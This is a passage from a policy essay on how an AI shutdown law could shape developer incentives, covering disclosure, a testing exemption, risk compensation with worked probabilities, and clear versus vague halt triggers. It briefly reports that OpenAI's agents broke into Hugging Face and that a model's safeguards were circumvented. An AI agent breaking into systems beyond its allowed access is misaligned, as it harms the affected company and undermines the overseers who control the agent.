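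In a hypothetical case, a company discovers that its model can help design a dangerous virus. If it reports this, it expects a 15% chance of a halt that would cost it 300, an expected loss of 45. If it says nothing, it expects a 10% chance that somebody finds out and a penalty of 200, an expected loss of 20. A company that cared only about money would keep quiet. Raising the penalty to 500 would make reporting cheaper than silence, and so would a promise of two weeks to fix the flaw before any halt order, if that cut the chance of a halt to 5%.

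Outside researchers who find a flaw in a model also have to decide whether to tell the government. Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model went offline worldwide. The next investor or customer who finds a flaw may tell only the developer. This would do little harm if the developer fixed the flaw quickly, but officials would lose an independent source of warnings.

No public evidence shows that AI companies have become more secretive for this reason, and one case suggests the opposite. In July, a month after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But a break-in at another company is much harder to hide than a worrying result from a private test, which a developer could leave out of a report.

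The AI Kill Switch Act could also give companies a reason to describe risky internal work as a test, because it exempts incidents during structured testing. CyberScoop complains that this excludes the kind of incident that prompted the bill. Limiting the exemption to harm that stays inside the test environment would remove much of the incentive to relabel work as testing.

### Taking more risk because a brake exists

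In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, supported the Kill Switch Act with the slogan "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". He predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release them faster, use them where more is at stake and win customers their competitors can't. Critics of safety technology call this behaviour risk compensation, meaning that people use some of the protection to take more risk.

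A study of car brakes supports the critics. In the 1980s researchers compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes and found about as many accidents in both groups. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took curves more sharply and had more near misses. When the taxi company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs, accidents fell.

Giving agents harder work because a shutdown system is in place isn't a mistake in itself, since customers get more useful agents. Suppose a developer without such a system has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. After installing one, it gives its agents more difficult work, and the yearly chance that one goes badly wrong rises to 6%. If the system stops nine out of ten such failures, the yearly chance of an accident falls to 0.6%. If it stops only half of them, the chance rises to 3%, and everyone would have been safer without the system.

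With these numbers, people are worse off unless the brake stops at least two-thirds of failures. The benefit supporters expect and the danger critics fear therefore come from the same change in behaviour, and which one results depends on whether the brake works as well as the developer believes. Regular tests on running systems, with results that outsiders can check, would be better evidence of that than the slogan.

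The slogan also leaves unclear who controls the brake. A developer that can stop its own agents has a reason to use them more boldly, but it has a reason to be careful if it knows that a government official can stop them, because the official may be slow to let them start again. However, it might also neglect its own safeguards if it assumes that the government would deal with any emergency. Making developers liable for the damage would reduce that temptation, much as the repair bills did in Munich.

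### What a clear trigger would change

A trigger is vague if a company can't tell in advance what would lead officials to halt its model, as in June. A clear trigger would help with some of these responses, but it would also make it possible for developers to design around the restriction.

| Response | With a vague trigger | With a clear trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hurrying | Companies rush when they sense trouble | They rush before a known date |
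| Staying just below a limit | Difficult, because nobody knows the limit | Easy |
| Moving work abroad | Likely if officials seem hostile | Still worthwhile if another country is laxer |
| Losing foreign customers | Customers fear an arbitrary cutoff | Smaller, if the rule ignores nationality |
| Investing less | Affects nearly all projects | Mostly affects projects the rule would stop |
| Disclosing less | Companies hide anything alarming | They hide whatever would set off a halt |
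| Taking more risk | Companies are less sure anyone will brake | They may go right up to the line |

Lower investment and lost customers depend most on rules being vague, because careful companies and ordinary buyers can't protect themselves from an order they can't predict. Developers would still rush and keep secrets under a clear rule. Landowners, for example, knew which trees to cut because they knew exactly what triggered restrictions under the Endangered Species Act.

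A clear limit needs a backup power to catch models designed to fall just below it. The law could let officials add a model that is about as dangerous as those already covered, if they publish a comparison. This would bring back a little uncertainty, mainly for developers working close to the limit. Applying the rule to models already on sale would remove most of the advantage of releasing early, but it would have no effect on weights that are already public.
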